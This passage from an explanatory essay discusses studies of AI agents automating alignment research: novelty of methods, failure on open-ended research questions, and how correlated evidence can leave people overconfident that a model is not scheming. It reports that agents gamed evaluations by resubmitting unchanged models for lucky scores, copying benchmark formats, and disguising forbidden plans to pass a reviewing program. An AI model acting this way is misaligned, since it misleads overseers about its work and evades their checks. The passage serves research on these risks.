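The study gives less clear evidence on whether the AIs can come up with new ideas. On the flattery problem, 98% of their methods used the same basic technique, which came from earlier human work. Removing the literature review cut the score on that problem from 29.4% to 20.7%, though this was tested in only a single run. Starting the AIs on a human researcher's idea didn't improve their results, but they had all already read the human literature. So the AIs mostly searched quickly through variations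 on known methods.

The AI's proposals could be more original when the researchers required it. An AI judge gave the winning method against flattery a novelty score of 39, but the winner scored 64 when the system accepted only sufficiently novel proposals. Human ideas averaged 36. In the simulated conversations, the more novel method did worse against flattery, though a novel method against power-seeking did much better. The judge's novelty ratings may also differ from an alignment researcher's.

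Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the AI resubmitted an unchanged model in case it scored higher by chance, which one of them called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In others, the AIs copied a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewing program. None of the 39 ended up among the methods the researchers reported. The 2.4% rate is less reassuring than it sounds because, as the researchers point out, their AIs weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

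In a separate early experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet's best method brought that version's score on a test of the ten problems to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. This somewhat resembles the plan's last step, in which researchers make a stronger system safe. But Anthropic had already given the unfinished version some alignment training, and the test covered only problems that people knew how to measure.

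Agents did much worse on open-ended research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by Kirgis and colleagues. The researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that others had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

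Two papers are a tiny sample, and authors may prefer answers that resemble their own, though they also know their questions better than almost any other reviewer would. The agents failed even though they had plenty of time and computing power, which suggests that more of either wouldn't have been enough on these questions.

### Work with a score and work without one

In the comments on the 2026 reappraisal of AGI Ruin, the reviewer defended training models on the parts of alignment research that a program can score. A critic replied that companies can't improve a model much at one job without also improving it at others, including AI research, and that scored tasks might be enough for AIs to learn to improve themselves. On this view, training on scored tasks advances AI capabilities more than alignment.

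A third participant argued that safety research might gain more because many safety experiments need far less computing power than experiments on making models more capable, so automated researchers can make more attempts for the same money. The half-hour training runs in the study by Chen and colleagues fit this description. But Chen and colleagues warn that harder problems may appear only after an AI has worked for days, in which case each test could take a long time. A researcher working around the clock can run 96 half-hour tests in two days, but only 26 two-week tests in a year.

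The same participant hoped that scored work would help with unscored work, for example by automating reviews or improving weak-to-strong supervision. Anthropic, which has a similar hope, says that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let AIs build up to problems whose outcomes people can't grade. But it is hard to know when a solution is general enough, because people can measure it only on problems they can grade.

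To describe the unscored part of the work, Bowkis and colleagues call a task fuzzy if it has no clear standard of success, and hard to supervise if people's judgement of it is systematically wrong. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to supervise. Deciding whether a set of experiments shows that a future AI is safe is fuzzy and hard to supervise. They argue that automated research could make people confident in a dangerous system even if none of the AIs doing the research was trying to deceive them.

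This could happen if every paper is correct but people combine them badly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden aim). All ten might rely on the same assumption, such as the theory that a model's character explains its behaviour.

Suppose people initially think a model is as likely as not to be scheming. Ten papers each report a test that an honest model always passes and a scheming model passes a third of the time. If the tests are independent and the model passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 1 in 59,000. But if there is a 10% chance that the tests' shared assumption is false, and every model passes every test in that case, the chance of scheming after ten passes is about 1 in 11.

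Running more copies makes this problem worse if they all think alike. The copies could write a thousand papers instead of ten, but if every paper shared the assumption, the chance of scheming would stay at 1 in 11. A group of human researchers might be more likely to include somebody who doubted the assumption and tested it. Developers could get some of this variety by imitating many different researchers, although one predictor would still generate all their work.

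Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train AIs for this kind of work. Developers could train them on similar tasks that people can judge and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an AI trained to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become good at designing better ones, but people would have to recognise a better test to know whether it had. Developers could instead break a hard judgement into easier ones, but the smaller judgements can still be hard, and existing methods for recombining them don't handle uncertainty that the judgements share well.
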